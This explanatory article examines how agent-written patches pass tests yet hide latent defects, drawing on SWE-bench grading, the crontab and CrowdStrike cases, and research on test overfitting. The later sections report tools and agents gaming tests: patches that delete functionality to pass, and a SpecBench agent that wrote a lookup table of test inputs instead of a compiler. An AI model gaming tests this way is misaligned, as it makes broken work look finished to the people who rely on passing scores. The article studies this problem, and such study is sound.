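# Evaluating agent-written code for defects that surface only under later changes

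## How a code change is judged today

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a software project's files, runs commands and edits code, usually in response to a written request. In most evaluations, the edits are judged by running a fixed set of tests, and the result applies only to the current code and the inputs tested. Edits that pass may still contain a defect that appears only later, when inputs grow, conditions around the software change, or someone works on the same code again.

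### Repositories, patches and tests

Programmers keep a project in a repository, which stores its files and a history of every saved change. Each saved change is a commit, and going back to a commit restores the project to its state at that moment. A patch is a set of edits in a standard text format. It lists the places to alter and puts a minus sign before each line to remove and a plus sign before each line to add. An agent-written change, or agent-written patch, is one that a coding agent produced.

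On GitHub, the largest host of repositories, a programmer proposes a patch by opening a pull request. Colleagues then do a code review, in which they read the edits, comment on particular lines and ask for revisions, before somebody merges or rejects the patch. Besides finding defects, code review also serves to spread knowledge within a team and share ownership of the code, according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026).

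A unit test is a short program that calls one piece of code with a chosen input and compares the result with an expected value. A regression test is any test that programmers keep and rerun to check that existing behaviour still works, so a unit test written for last month's bug fix can serve as a regression test for this month's changes.

Every test needs an oracle, which is a way to tell whether the program's output is right. In a unit test, the oracle is the expected value that the programmer typed in. It can also be a second program that computes the same thing, or a person who checks the result. The oracle problem is that nobody has written down the right answer for nearly all inputs, and working it out may take as much effort as writing the program did. A test suite therefore covers only the few inputs for which somebody knew or chose an answer.

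### A patch that passes three tests and is wrong on a fourth input

Suppose a web shop splits its search results into pages and uses this Python function to work out how many pages it needs:

```python
def page_count(items, per_page):
    return items // per_page
```

The double slash divides and throws away the remainder. A customer reports that a search with 25 results, at 10 to a page, shows only two pages, so the last five results never appear. A coding agent reads the report and changes the second line:

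```python
    return items // per_page + 1
```

The project has three tests for the function, covering 25 items, 7 items, and a page size of zero, which should produce an error. The agent's patch passes all three. The last row of the table shows an input that none of the tests includes.

| Items, page size | Right answer | Old code | Patched code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 10 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 7, 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
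| 5, 0 | error | error | error |
| 20, 10 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

With 20 items, the customer now sees an empty third page. The old code handled that case correctly, so the patch fixed one bug and introduced another. A correct version rounds up, for instance with `(items + per_page - 1) // per_page`.

The fault appears whenever the number of items is an exact multiple of the page size, which is one count in ten when a page holds 10 items. Three item counts picked at random would all miss it about 73 percent of the time (0.9³), and a tester would need 29 random picks for a 95 percent chance of hitting it. Programmers do not pick at random, and an experienced one might well try 20 straight away. But they would first have to realize that exact multiples are a special case, and whoever wrote these three tests was thinking about a missing last page.

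A plausible patch is one that passes the available tests, whether or not it is correct. The agent's patch here is plausible but wrong. The reference patch, which some papers call the gold or golden patch, is the change that the project's developers accepted for the same task.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

The best-known benchmarks for coding agents apply the same procedure to real projects. To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request on the project's page) and that changed the project's test files. A script then split each pull request into a test patch, which contained the edits to files with a word such as "test" in their path, and a reference patch, which contained everything else.

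Next they ran the tests in those files twice, first without the reference patch and then with it. Tests that failed the first time and passed the second are fail-to-pass tests, and those that passed both times are pass-to-pass tests. In the shop example, the tests with 25 and 7 items are fail-to-pass and the one with a page size of zero is pass-to-pass. Jimenez and colleagues dropped any pull request that had no fail-to-pass test, or whose tests call a function or class that the developers had introduced, since nobody working from the issue alone could guess its name. That left 2,294 tasks.

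The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository at its starting commit, just before the developers' fix. It sees neither the tests nor the reference patch. Once it has submitted a patch, grading runs as follows:

1. Restore the repository to the starting commit and install the project.
2. Apply the developers' test patch.
3. Apply the agent's patch. If it does not fit the files, try to repair its format; if that fails too, the score is zero.
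4. Run the test files that the test patch edited, and record a pass or a fail for each test.
5. Compare the record with the two lists.

A task counts as resolved only when all of its fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests pass. A test missing from the record counts as a failure. A system's score on the benchmark is the percentage of tasks it resolves.

Fail-to-pass tests are meant to show that the patch addresses the issue, and pass-to-pass tests that it leaves existing behaviour alone. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests and one fail-to-pass test, in codebases that average 438,000 lines, so for most tasks only one test checks whether the reported problem is fixed.

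The pass-to-pass list is also limited to tests in files that the original pull request edited, so a patch can break something tested in another file and still count as a success. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) cites work in which researchers ran the whole test suite and found that some models' patches had caused regressions.

I think the original purpose of the tests matters more than the numbers, because the benchmark uses the tests in a way the people who wrote them never intended.

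The developers who wrote the tests used in SWE-bench-style grading already had a finished fix. They wanted to show that it worked and to be warned if the bug returned. The author knew the code and a maintainer had decided to merge the change, so the test was one piece of evidence among several. Nobody designed it to tell correct patches from incorrect ones among all those a stranger might submit, but SWE-bench-style grading uses it for that purpose and considers no other evidence.

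### Wrong verdicts in both directions

An evaluation produces a false acceptance when it passes a wrong change, as the three tests did with the shop's page count, and a false rejection when it fails a correct one.

In the shop example, the tests could also reject a correct patch. The customer's report does not mention searches that find nothing. Rounding up gives zero pages for zero items, which is reasonable, but a developer might prefer one page saying "no results". Suppose the developers' fix returns 1 in that case and their tests check for it. A patch that rounds up correctly then fails, although it does everything the report requested, while the faulty patch that always adds one passes.

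Tests with this kind of flaw are common enough to distort scores. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 SWE-bench tasks that human annotators screened for clear descriptions and fair tests. OpenAI, which created the set, later audited the 27.6 percent of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent of those had tests that reject working solutions. Even if every task outside the audit is sound, at least 16 percent of the benchmark, or about 82 tasks, is flawed. Brand and Denain's earlier estimate of 5 to 10 percent therefore looks too low. They had inspected 40 tasks that none of five leading systems could solve and found 14 invalid.

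Both audits started from tasks that models fail. This is a sensible way to find false rejections, because repeated failures by strong systems give people a reason to inspect a task. It cannot find false acceptances, because a wrong patch that passes is scored as a success, leaving no failure to investigate.

As scores rise, this blind spot affects more accepted patches. In 2023 the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested resolved 1.96 percent of tasks, so there were few accepted patches that could be defective. SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, uses the same style of grading, with new tests for the feature and a check that existing functions still work. OpenAI reports that pass rates on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, or from about 170 accepted patches to about 587. Jarmak (2026) states in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a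 passing score supports a claim about capability only if the oracle (here, the tests) rejects incorrect work.

### More changes and less time to read them

Outside benchmarks, a human reviewer has traditionally looked for defects that the tests miss. The growth in agent-written code is putting this review under strain. According to *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's annual report on platform activity, agents started more than 40 percent of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17 percent in March. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, notes that the figure is a share of pull requests, not lines of code, and is a minimum because GitHub can count only the agents it detects. Agent-started pull requests are also more likely than others to change multiple files (87 percent against 79 percent), which gives reviewers more to check.

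*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a target of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, about 90 percent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI authorship. Pull requests had roughly tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. AI review filled much of the gap.

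He and colleagues also found that the rates of reverts and follow-up fixes stayed flat. This is evidence against a large increase in obvious breakage. It is much weaker evidence against an increase in faults that nobody has triggered yet, because a team reverts a change only after noticing that something is wrong with it.

Code review is under strain at more than one company. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 companies and estimate that adopting coding agents raised pull requests by 23 percent and lines of code by 30 percent, with no statistically significant rise in finished work. They attribute the difference to code review, which took longer and led to revisions for a larger share of changes. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those who answered the question, 56 percent said that keeping up with reviews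 had become harder, while 22 percent leaned toward the opposite view. Developers who used AI to help with reviews did not report less difficulty.

In the same survey, 40 percent of respondents said they now encounter subtly incorrect code more often than before AI-assisted authoring, while 26 percent said they encounter it less often. Developers told Newman and colleagues in interviews that such changes may come with passing tests, and that recognizing the harm requires knowledge of the surrounding system. One described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but damaged the way people view their mail 99 percent of the time, which the team discovered after merging the code.

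## What makes a defect latent, and which future changes count

The web shop's page-count patch was already wrong when the agent saved it, but no customer could notice until a search returned an exact multiple of ten items. Specialists in dependable computing call the mistake in the code a fault, the wrong value it produces an error, and the trouble a user sees a failure. These terms make "latent" easier to define.

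### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error.

In the shop, the fault is the `+ 1` that the agent wrote. When a search finds 20 items, the function returns 3 instead of 2, and that wrong value in memory is the error. The failure happens when the customer opens an empty third page. If the shop never displayed the page count, the error could occur without causing a failure.

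A fault is active while it produces an error and dormant the rest of the time. The `+ 1` is dormant in a search with 25 results and active in one with 20. Avižienis and colleagues use the term "activation pattern" for an input that makes a dormant fault active. They write that most faults remaining in large programs after development become active only under complicated combinations of internal state and outside requests, which are rare and hard to reproduce. A passing test suite shows only that none of its inputs led to a visible failure.

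The requirements for correct service are not always written down. A system can comply with its specification and still be unacceptable to its users, in which case the fault is in the specification. Avižienis and colleagues concede that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable". In the shop example, the empty page is clearly a failure, even though the customer never mentioned searches with 20 results.

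### A definition that names the changes

Every program fails under some change. Deleting a file that the program needs will break it, for example, but no sensible reviewer would blame the last patch for that. Saying that a patch "will break later" therefore has no definite meaning without specifying which changes count.

A latent defect is a fault that causes no failure under today's checks but would cause one under a stated, plausible change in inputs, environment or surrounding code. An evaluator can deliberately make such a change, called a perturbation, to see whether the patch still behaves correctly.

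Let *D* be the set of inputs that the software must handle today, *R* the requirements it must meet today, and Δ the stated set of perturbations. Latent defects then come in two kinds:

- An **undetected present fault** exists when the code already violates *R* for at least one input in *D*, and no test includes such an input.
- A **change-dependent fault** exists when the code satisfies *R* for every input in *D*, but at least one perturbation in Δ produces a system that violates a requirement still in force.

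The table applies the definition to four versions of the shop's code, and separates latent defects from poor style and missing features.

| Code in the shop | What happens | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| `items // per_page + 1` | Wrong today for 20 items at 10 to a page | Undetected present fault |
| `(items + 9) // 10`, while the page size is always 10 | Right today, wrong once the owner sets the page size to 20 | Change-dependent fault |
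| The correct formula, with variables named `a` and `b` | Right today and at any page size, but slower to read | Poor style |
| The correct formula, in a shop that later wants one endless page | Nobody had asked for this | Missing feature |

With 25 items and a page size of 20, the hard-coded formula gives three pages instead of two. If the shop already let customers choose 20 items per page, the same line would be a present fault that no one had detected. So a reviewer has to know both what the code does and what the software must do today to classify a defect.

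Poor style can contribute to a later failure, for instance when a programmer misreads `a` and `b` and swaps them. But the new mistake causes the failure, and the old code would have kept working. More generally, when software breaks after an edit, the fault may lie in the edit. To blame the earlier patch, an evaluator needs to show that the same edit would have worked on top of another patch the agent could have written at the time. The developers' reference patch is the obvious candidate, although it can bias the comparison, as the crontab case below illustrates.

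A change-dependent fault may also not qualify as a fault at all, since by the 2004 definition a fault causes an error, and this code causes none until someone alters the system around it. However, Avižienis and colleagues list maintainability, the ability to undergo modifications and repairs, among the attributes of a dependable system, and add that a given system may not need every attribute. Code that breaks under an ordinary edit lacks something its owners want today if people will edit the project for years, but not if it is a script that someone runs once and deletes.

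### Two ways to print a warning

FrontierCode is a benchmark from the AI company Cognition that estimates whether a project's maintainers would merge an agent's patch. One of its tasks comes from jsonschema, a C++ project. The agent must create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds the prefix "warning:" to a message and sends it to standard error. It must then use this function wherever the program prints a warning.

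Some warnings run over several lines. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, report that Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the opening line through the helper. With invented messages, the difference looks like this:

```cpp
// What the maintainer wants
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes all identifiers.\n"
              << "Links to them may stop working.\n";

// What the agent writes
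LOG_WARNING() << "This removes all identifiers.\n";
std::cerr     << "Links to them may stop working.\n";
```

`std::cerr` is the C++ stream for standard error. The two versions print the same text as long as the helper returns that stream. Lu and colleagues point out that the agent's version contains the assumption that this will stay true, and repeats it wherever the program prints a long warning.

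Suppose a maintainer edits the helper so that warnings go to a log file. In the agent's version, the first line of each warning goes to the file and the rest still appears on the screen. This edit arguably changes the requirements, because the task required warnings to go to standard error. But an edit that keeps that requirement can also expose the defect. If the helper collected its output and sent it to standard error in batches, the second line of a warning could appear before the first.

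No input reveals the problem today, so in terms of behaviour this is a change-dependent fault. A strict reader of the task might also say the agent left the job unfinished, because the maintainer asked for a helper that encapsulates *all* warning output and the continuation lines are part of the warning. The wording of the request is also good evidence that the change was foreseeable, since developers usually gather warnings into one function so they can alter them all in one place. However, Lu and colleagues inferred the failure from reading the code, and the modification they describe is hypothetical.

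### A name that later code needed

In the crontab case, the failure actually occurred. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-Maintain, a benchmark built from sequences of three tasks in a project's real history. An agent attempts each later task twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from the code left by its own earlier work.

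One sequence comes from parse_crontab, a Python library for parsing the schedules that tell a computer when to run recurring jobs. The first task was to make its `CronTab` class work under Python 3. Older versions of Python had an `xrange` function for counting through loops. Python 3 removed it, and its `range` does the same thing.

The developers put a few lines at the top of the module (the source file) that define `xrange` as another name for `range` under Python 3. They also define `_number_types` there, a list of the number types the library accepts. The agent, Claude Code running the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, defined neither. It replaced the outdated names only inside `next()`, the method the task exercised.

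Both versions passed the tests for that task and for the one after it. Later commits from the project's history added code that used `xrange` and `_number_types`. In the third task, the agent had to make the library accept `sun` (Sunday) as the end of a range of weekdays. It succeeded when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own, 8 of the 10 tests failed with a NameError, Python's error for an undefined name, in code unrelated to weekdays. Python looks up a name inside a function only when it runs that line, so the missing definitions caused no errors until the new code ran.

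Pan and colleagues conclude that the agent fixed the symptoms the tests exercised but left a module-wide requirement unmet. If any other function in the module still called `xrange` when the agent finished the first task, `CronTab` did not fully work under Python 3, and the patch contained an undetected present fault. But Pan and colleagues trace the failure to code added later, which makes the defect change-dependent.

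The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agent, because the developers wrote the new code for a module that already had their definitions at the top. A programmer working on the agent's version would have had no `xrange` to call, and would probably have typed `range` or seen the NameError on the first run. Arguably, the agent should have expected more code that used `xrange`, since the name was familiar to anyone who wrote Python 2. But nobody could have expected `_number_types`, which the developers made up. SWE-bench leaves out tasks whose tests depend on such invented names, and by the same reasoning, part of this failure should not count.

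### The twenty-first field

The largest of the three failures involved human-written code. CrowdStrike is a security company whose Falcon sensor runs on customers' Windows computers. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a bad memory access can crash the whole machine. To react quickly to new attacks, the company sends the sensor new detection rules as data files, without changing the sensor's code.

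In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a sensor with a new type of rule. According to its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition of this rule type listed 21 input fields, but the code that fed the rules supplied only 20 values. The mismatch stayed hidden because every rule in the company's automated tests, a fixed set of 12 cases, had a wildcard in the 21st field. So did the rules it sent to customers over the following months. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor did not need to read the missing value.

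On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a rule with a specific criterion in the 21st field. A validation program checked the rule against the definition, which allowed 21 fields, and approved it. The sensor then tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20, reached memory past the end, and crashed Windows.

The fault in CrowdStrike's sensor was an undetected present fault rather than a change-dependent one, even though the software worked for five months and broke when a new configuration arrived. The definition had permitted a criterion in the 21st field since February, but the code could not handle one. The July rule was an activation pattern for this existing fault. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) describes a sensor that expected 20 fields and an update that provided 21, which could lead a reader to blame the update. The longer account places the mismatch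 in the February release.

The sensor also lacked a bounds check, a test that a requested item lies within the list before the program reads it. Taken alone, this was a change-dependent fault, harmless until somebody made the number of fields in the definition differ from the number in the code. On the day of the crash, CrowdStrike wrote a check that compares the two numbers when it builds the software. It added the bounds check six days later.

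### Which changes are foreseeable

An evaluator can look for an undetected present fault without predicting anything about the requirements, because the code is already wrong, but for a change-dependent fault, someone has to decide which changes belong in the stated set. Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, sorts changes into foreseen (such as the next version of a program), foreseeable (such as a new hardware platform), and unforeseen (such as a drastic shift in what users request). Blaming a patch for failing under an unforeseen change would be unreasonable, but after a failure, nearly any change can look like one that someone should have expected.

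One source of evidence is how people use the software. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) defines an operational profile as a quantitative description of how people will use a system. In slides on the method, Musa (1999) gives the example of a telephone service where 18 percent of operations are answered voice calls without a pager, 17 percent are unanswered ones and 15 percent are fax calls. A tester can then divide testing effort in proportion to use.

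Profiles help predict how often a fault will cause trouble as use grows. If one call in a million activates the fault, that happens about once in three years at 1,000 calls a day, and about once a day at a million. But a profile covers operations, not edits to the code, so it gives no probability that someone will rewrite `LOG_WARNING()`. A profile based on past use can also miss new cases. No CrowdStrike rule of this type had used the 21st field before July 2024, so a profile compiled from the company's earlier rules would have given that case a probability of zero.

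The repository's history records edits that people actually made. Pan and colleagues used real later commits for this reason, and in 122 of their 200 later tasks, the developers changed a file they had already changed earlier in the sequence. An evaluator who replays history cannot be accused of inventing an unlikely change. But replaying history relies on hindsight, since the agent could see only the project's past when it wrote the patch. The developers also fitted their later commits to their own earlier code, as the crontab case shows.

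Software architects have tried to write down likely changes in advance. In the Software Architecture Analysis Method (SAAM) and its successor, Architecture-Level Modifiability Analysis (ALMA), an analyst interviews a system's stakeholders and collects change scenarios, which are short descriptions, often a single sentence, of something the system may have to do in future. The analyst then works out with the developers which components each scenario would affect. When the aim is to find risks, ALMA's users multiply the cost of each change by its probability and look for results that are too high.

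Who writes the scenarios seems to affect their quality. In a controlled experiment in the dissertation *Architecture-Level Modifiability Analysis*, groups whose members had prepared individually produced better sets of scenarios than individuals or unprepared groups did.

At least one study has tested such forecasts against later events. In *How Well can we Predict Changes at Architecture Design Time?*, Lassing, Rijsenbrij and van Vliet returned to a Dutch customs system two years after they had analysed it with ALMA. They compared the changes stakeholders had predicted with the 117 change requests the owners had since submitted, and concluded that the evolution of the system, which had taken more than 60 person-years to develop, remained "to a large extent, unpredictable". They thought analysts could do better by challenging the initial requirements. They also found that some of the decisions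 that determine how easily a system can change do not appear in its documentation.

For each task in Cognition's FrontierCode, a project maintainer decides which faults would block a merge and documents the reasons. Maintainers know which parts of the code change often and what is planned for them. But they may treat a personal habit as a requirement, so the task's writer checks the criteria by trying to write a valid solution that differs from the expected one. If that solution fails the criteria, they are too rigid. FrontierCode does not report how often the changes its maintainers anticipated later happened.

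These sources suit different kinds of change, and none is sufficient alone. A reasonable standard is that a change was foreseeable if someone with the task, the code and the project's history up to that day could have named it and given a reason to expect it. Under this standard, a new use of `xrange` was foreseeable but a new use of `_number_types` was not. Whoever names the change should not have seen the patch under evaluation, because anyone who has seen it can find some edit that breaks it.

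### Should a patch lose marks for failing later?

The argument for marking down a patch because of a change-dependent fault needs five premises:

1. People will go on changing the software after they accept the patch.
2. When the agent wrote the patch, the change in question was foreseeable.
3. The patch fails under that change, and a different patch that the agent could have written would have kept working.
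4. The sturdier patch would have cost less than the expected cost of the failure.
5. The person who requested the patch wanted code that lasts, as well as code that works today.

If all five are true, the two patches are not equally good, and an evaluator who gives them the same score has missed the difference. An undetected present fault is a defect without any of these premises, because the code is already wrong even if nobody edits the project again.

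Many programmers would object that "you aren't gonna need it". This slogan comes from extreme programming, a development method that favours simple designs and short cycles, and it means that a programmer should not build for a need that has not arisen. Most imagined changes never come, and those that do often take a different form from the one the programmer prepared for. Everyone who works on the program still has to read, test and maintain the extra code, which can contain faults. Programmers call this extra code speculative generality, and an agent could produce a great deal of it if its score depended on its code surviving imagined changes.

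The objection is mainly to premises 2 and 4, and it can be expressed as a calculation. Let *p* be the probability that the change arrives in the form the programmer expected, *L* the loss if the code is not ready for it, and *g* the effort of preparing, including the burden of the extra code. Preparing is worthwhile only if *p* × *L* is greater than *g*. If preparing takes an hour and an unprepared team would lose five hours, *p* must be greater than 20 percent.

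Lassing and colleagues' result is evidence that *p* is often low. Avižienis and colleagues give an example of a high *g*. They warn that unjustifiably strict requirements raise development costs and can even make a project fail, citing a planned air traffic control system for the United States. The original limit was three seconds of complete outage a year. Development failed, wasting $1.5 billion, and the new contract in 1994 allowed five minutes. Avižienis and colleagues also cite the project as a case of an organization that lacked the competence for the job, so the strict limit was not the only problem.

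It is less clear how much of this applies to small patches. Lassing and colleagues studied complex changes to the architecture of a large information system. It is much easier to guess that someone will one day edit a function meant to keep all warnings in one place than to guess which new rule customs officials will want in two years. This is a reason to think that *p* is higher for some local changes, but it is not a measurement.

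The three cases also differ in how much work it takes to prevent the defect. In the `LOG_WARNING()` example, *g* is practically zero, because the maintainer's version is no longer than the agent's and adds no feature, option or layer. The slogan advises against building things that nobody needs yet, so it does not apply here. Even a small chance that someone will edit the helper justifies the better version. In the CrowdStrike case, a bounds check would have taken little work and *L* was enormous, so the check was worth adding even if a mismatch seemed unlikely.

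The crontab example is closer. The developers' definitions took only a few lines, so *g* was low, but *L* may have been low too. A NameError that stops 8 tests out of 10 is hard to miss, and a programmer who sees it can add the missing names in minutes. The failure looks severe in a benchmark because it makes the agent fail the whole task. A warning that goes partly to a file and partly to the screen breaks no test and might go unnoticed for months, so it could well do a team more harm.

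After the objection, premise 1 still holds for any project that people maintain, but not for throwaway scripts. Premise 2 holds only for changes supported by evidence available at the time of the patch, which excludes most of the changes a worried programmer can imagine. Premise 3 can be tested by experiment, provided the later edit does not depend on details of the reference patch. Premise 4 holds when the sturdier version takes almost no extra effort or the failure would be very damaging, and is doubtful in between. Premise 5 depends on the request and the project's guidelines, so an evaluator who wants durable code should make sure the agent is told this.

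Settling these points before anyone runs the later change also helps the evaluator avoid penalizing a patch for bad luck. Avižienis and colleagues observe that developers sometimes introduce a fault through a deliberate trade-off, and often recognize it as a fault only after the system has behaved unacceptably. A programmer who doesn't prepare for a change with a 5 percent chance of happening may have made a good decision, even if the change then happens. An evaluator who looks only at the outcome would still mark the patch down.

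By the same reasoning, preparing too much for future changes is also a fault. FrontierCode's graders can limit which files a patch touches, how many lines it adds and where in a file it makes edits. If an agent responded to the warning task by building a configurable logging system, its code would be ready for many future changes but could still fail for going beyond what the maintainer had asked for.

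## Why code selected for passing tests can fit only those tests

A weak test suite causes more trouble when someone uses it to choose between patches. Suppose an agent writes fifty patches for the web shop's page-count bug and keeps the first one that passes the three tests. Rounding up passes, and so does always adding one. So would a function that returned 3 for 25 items and 1 for 7 items, and raised an error for anything else. The tests reject most wrong patches, but the test results can't distinguish the wrong patches that pass from the correct ones.

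Test overfitting occurs when code passes the tests used to produce or choose it but fails other tests of the same requirements. The term comes from machine learning, where a model overfits if it matches its training examples but does badly on new ones. An overfitted patch already contains a fault that the original tests did not reveal, since the other tests check the same requirements with different inputs.

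### Repair tools that deleted the problem

Researchers observed test overfitting before language models could write patches. GenProg, an automated repair tool for C programs, made random edits by deleting code or copying it from elsewhere in the program. It ran the tests on each version and kept editing the better ones until a version passed every test. A published evaluation credited it with fixing 55 of 105 defects.

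Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined those patches and found correct ones for only 2 of the 105 defects. For 37 of the 55 supposed fixes, the patches gave wrong outputs even on the test suite's own inputs, because some test scripts checked only that the program had exited without an error code. Of the 110 patches that gave correct outputs on those inputs, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. Deleting faulty code is an easy way to stop the faulty behaviour, and the patch passes if no test checks what the code was meant to do. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, and it found correct patches for three defects, one more than GenProg.

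*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, also published in 2015, by Smith, Barr and colleagues, measured overfitting directly. They collected 998 buggy programs from students in an introductory C course. Each assignment had two independent test suites, one written by the instructor from the requirements and one generated by a tool from a reference solution. GenProg and a similar tool used the instructor's suite to find patches, which Smith and colleagues then scored on the other suite. The median patch passed every test used to find it and 75 percent of the tests in the other suite. The students' own fixes also overfitted, and the tools did no worse.

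### How likely is a passing patch to be correct?

Let *p* be the chance that a candidate patch is correct and *f* the chance that a wrong one passes the tests. Assume for now that a correct patch always passes. A fraction *p* of all candidates are then correct and pass, and a fraction (1 − *p*)*f* are wrong and pass. The chance that a passing patch is correct is the first fraction divided by the sum of the two:

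P(correct given pass) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The table applies this to 1,000 candidates for each of two tasks, with tests that let through one wrong patch in five (*f* = 0.2).

| | Easier task, *p* = 0.4 | Harder task, *p* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and pass | 400 | 20 |
| Wrong | 600 | 980 |
| Wrong, but pass | 120 | 196 |
| P(correct given pass) | 400/520, about 0.77 | 20/216, about 0.09 |

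The tests are equally good in both columns, but passing them is decent evidence that a patch is correct on the easier task and very poor evidence on the harder one. For nine in ten passing patches on the harder task to be correct, the tests could let through only about one in every 440 wrong patches.

Real tests also reject some correct patches. If a correct patch passes with probability *c*, the formula is the same except that *f*/*c* replaces *f*. Stricter tests therefore help only if they reduce *f* by a larger proportion than *c*.

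### Trying again until something passes

The formula contains no term for the number of attempts, so if attempts at a task are independent, the first patch to pass is equally likely to be correct whether it came on attempt one or attempt fifty. More attempts only make it more likely that some patch passes. On the harder task, a single attempt passes about 22 percent of the time, and at least one of ten attempts passes about 91 percent of the time, but nine out of ten patches submitted this way are wrong.

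Across a mixed set of tasks, later passes are worse than earlier ones. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, explain this with a model that has two kinds of task. They took its values from the results of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. The model gets 87 percent of attempts right on easy tasks, which make up 58 percent of the set, and 13 percent on hard ones. The tests accept every correct answer and a quarter of the wrong ones. Working through their model for 1,000 tasks, and retrying only those where nothing has passed yet, gives these rounded figures:

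| Attempt | Tasks still open | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong share of new passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 559 | 110 | 16% |
| 2 | 331 | 85 | 61 | 42% |
| 3 | 184 | 28 | 39 | 58% |
| 4 | 117 | 16 | 25 | 62% |

Most of the easy tasks drop out after the first attempt. By the third attempt, 97 percent of the remaining tasks are hard, and the tests accept more wrong answers than right ones.

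If the harm from a wrong answer equals the benefit of a right one, the third attempt does more harm than good. Stroebl and colleagues also measured the effect on real samples, using the original HumanEval tests as the filter and a much larger hidden suite to decide which answers were correct. When they set the harm from a wrong answer at four times the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for each of the four models they plotted. The share of wrong answers rose much faster for some models than for others, and the researchers could not explain why.

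They also found that several weaker models, even with unlimited attempts, could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, because too many of their answers that passed the tests were wrong. They suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile code that suits the limited tests. That may be true, but weaker models also have a lower *p*, so the formula predicts the same pattern even if every model's mistakes are equally hard to catch.

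### Where the independence assumption fails

In the two-kinds model, attempts are independent only once the difficulty of the task is fixed. When the difficulty is unknown, a failed first attempt suggests that the task is hard and that the second will probably fail too. An evaluator who puts a benchmark's average *p* into the formula will therefore be too optimistic about patches that arrive after many failures.

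Attempts at a single task can also depend on each other. A model that overlooks exact multiples of the page size once will probably overlook them again, and each of its `+ 1` patches will pass the same three tests. *f* is 1 for that mistake and 0 for a mistake that breaks the 25-item case, so an average of 0.2 describes neither. Generating fifty patches that share a misunderstanding is therefore little better than generating one. Consistent with this, Stroebl and colleagues found that a subset of tasks with poor tests caused most of the overfitting.

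The assumption fails most clearly when an agent reads the test results and revises its patch. Each attempt then builds on the last, and the agent can move toward whatever the tests happen to check. This raises *f* even though nobody has changed the tests.

### Overfitting in real repositories

Software projects rarely have a test for a newly reported bug, so some repair systems write their own from the report. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) checked whether patches that passed such tests also passed the benchmark's hidden tests. They used 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and two models that are now old, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. For each task, one existing system wrote a patch and another wrote a test, both using the same model.

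With Claude, 229 patches passed the generated test and 50 of them failed the hidden tests, an overfitting rate of 21.8 percent. With GPT-4o, the rate was 33.0 percent. Some of the patches that failed may be correct, since SWE-bench's hidden tests sometimes reject working solutions.

For the other 220 tasks, Claude could see the failing test and revise the code or the test for up to 15 rounds. This produced 22 more passes, of which 14 failed the hidden tests. The overall overfitting rate rose to 25.5 percent (35.9 percent with GPT-4o). The other eight patches passed the hidden tests, but the net gain was only five, because one of those tasks had been solved before the revision and two other patches went from correct to incorrect.

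The failure rate of 14 in 22 may mean that showing a model the test teaches it to satisfy the test, but it may also reflect how the tasks were selected. The first patch had already failed on all 220 tasks, so they were probably harder than average, and that alone would make passes on them less reliable. When Ahmed and colleagues hid the test and told Claude only that it had failed, 13 of 18 new passes were wrong. With so few patches, the two explanations are hard to separate.

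They also gave the models the benchmark's own hidden tests. Of the Claude patches that then passed those tests, 5.8 percent broke existing behaviour, as did 11.3 percent of GPT-4o's. These low figures make the method look somewhat better than it is, because once the model has seen the hidden tests, only the older regression tests are left to catch a mistake. A patch that fits only the revealed tests would go unnoticed.

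Newer agents overfit on larger jobs. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build 30 programs, ranging from a parser for a data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests combined the same features in ways the written specification required, for example by joining two database tables and grouping the results in one query. Nearly all the agents came close to full marks on the visible tests. Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones, depending on how the researchers organized its attempts. More rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap. In one extreme case, an agent asked to write a compiler produced a 2,900-line lookup table of the test inputs.

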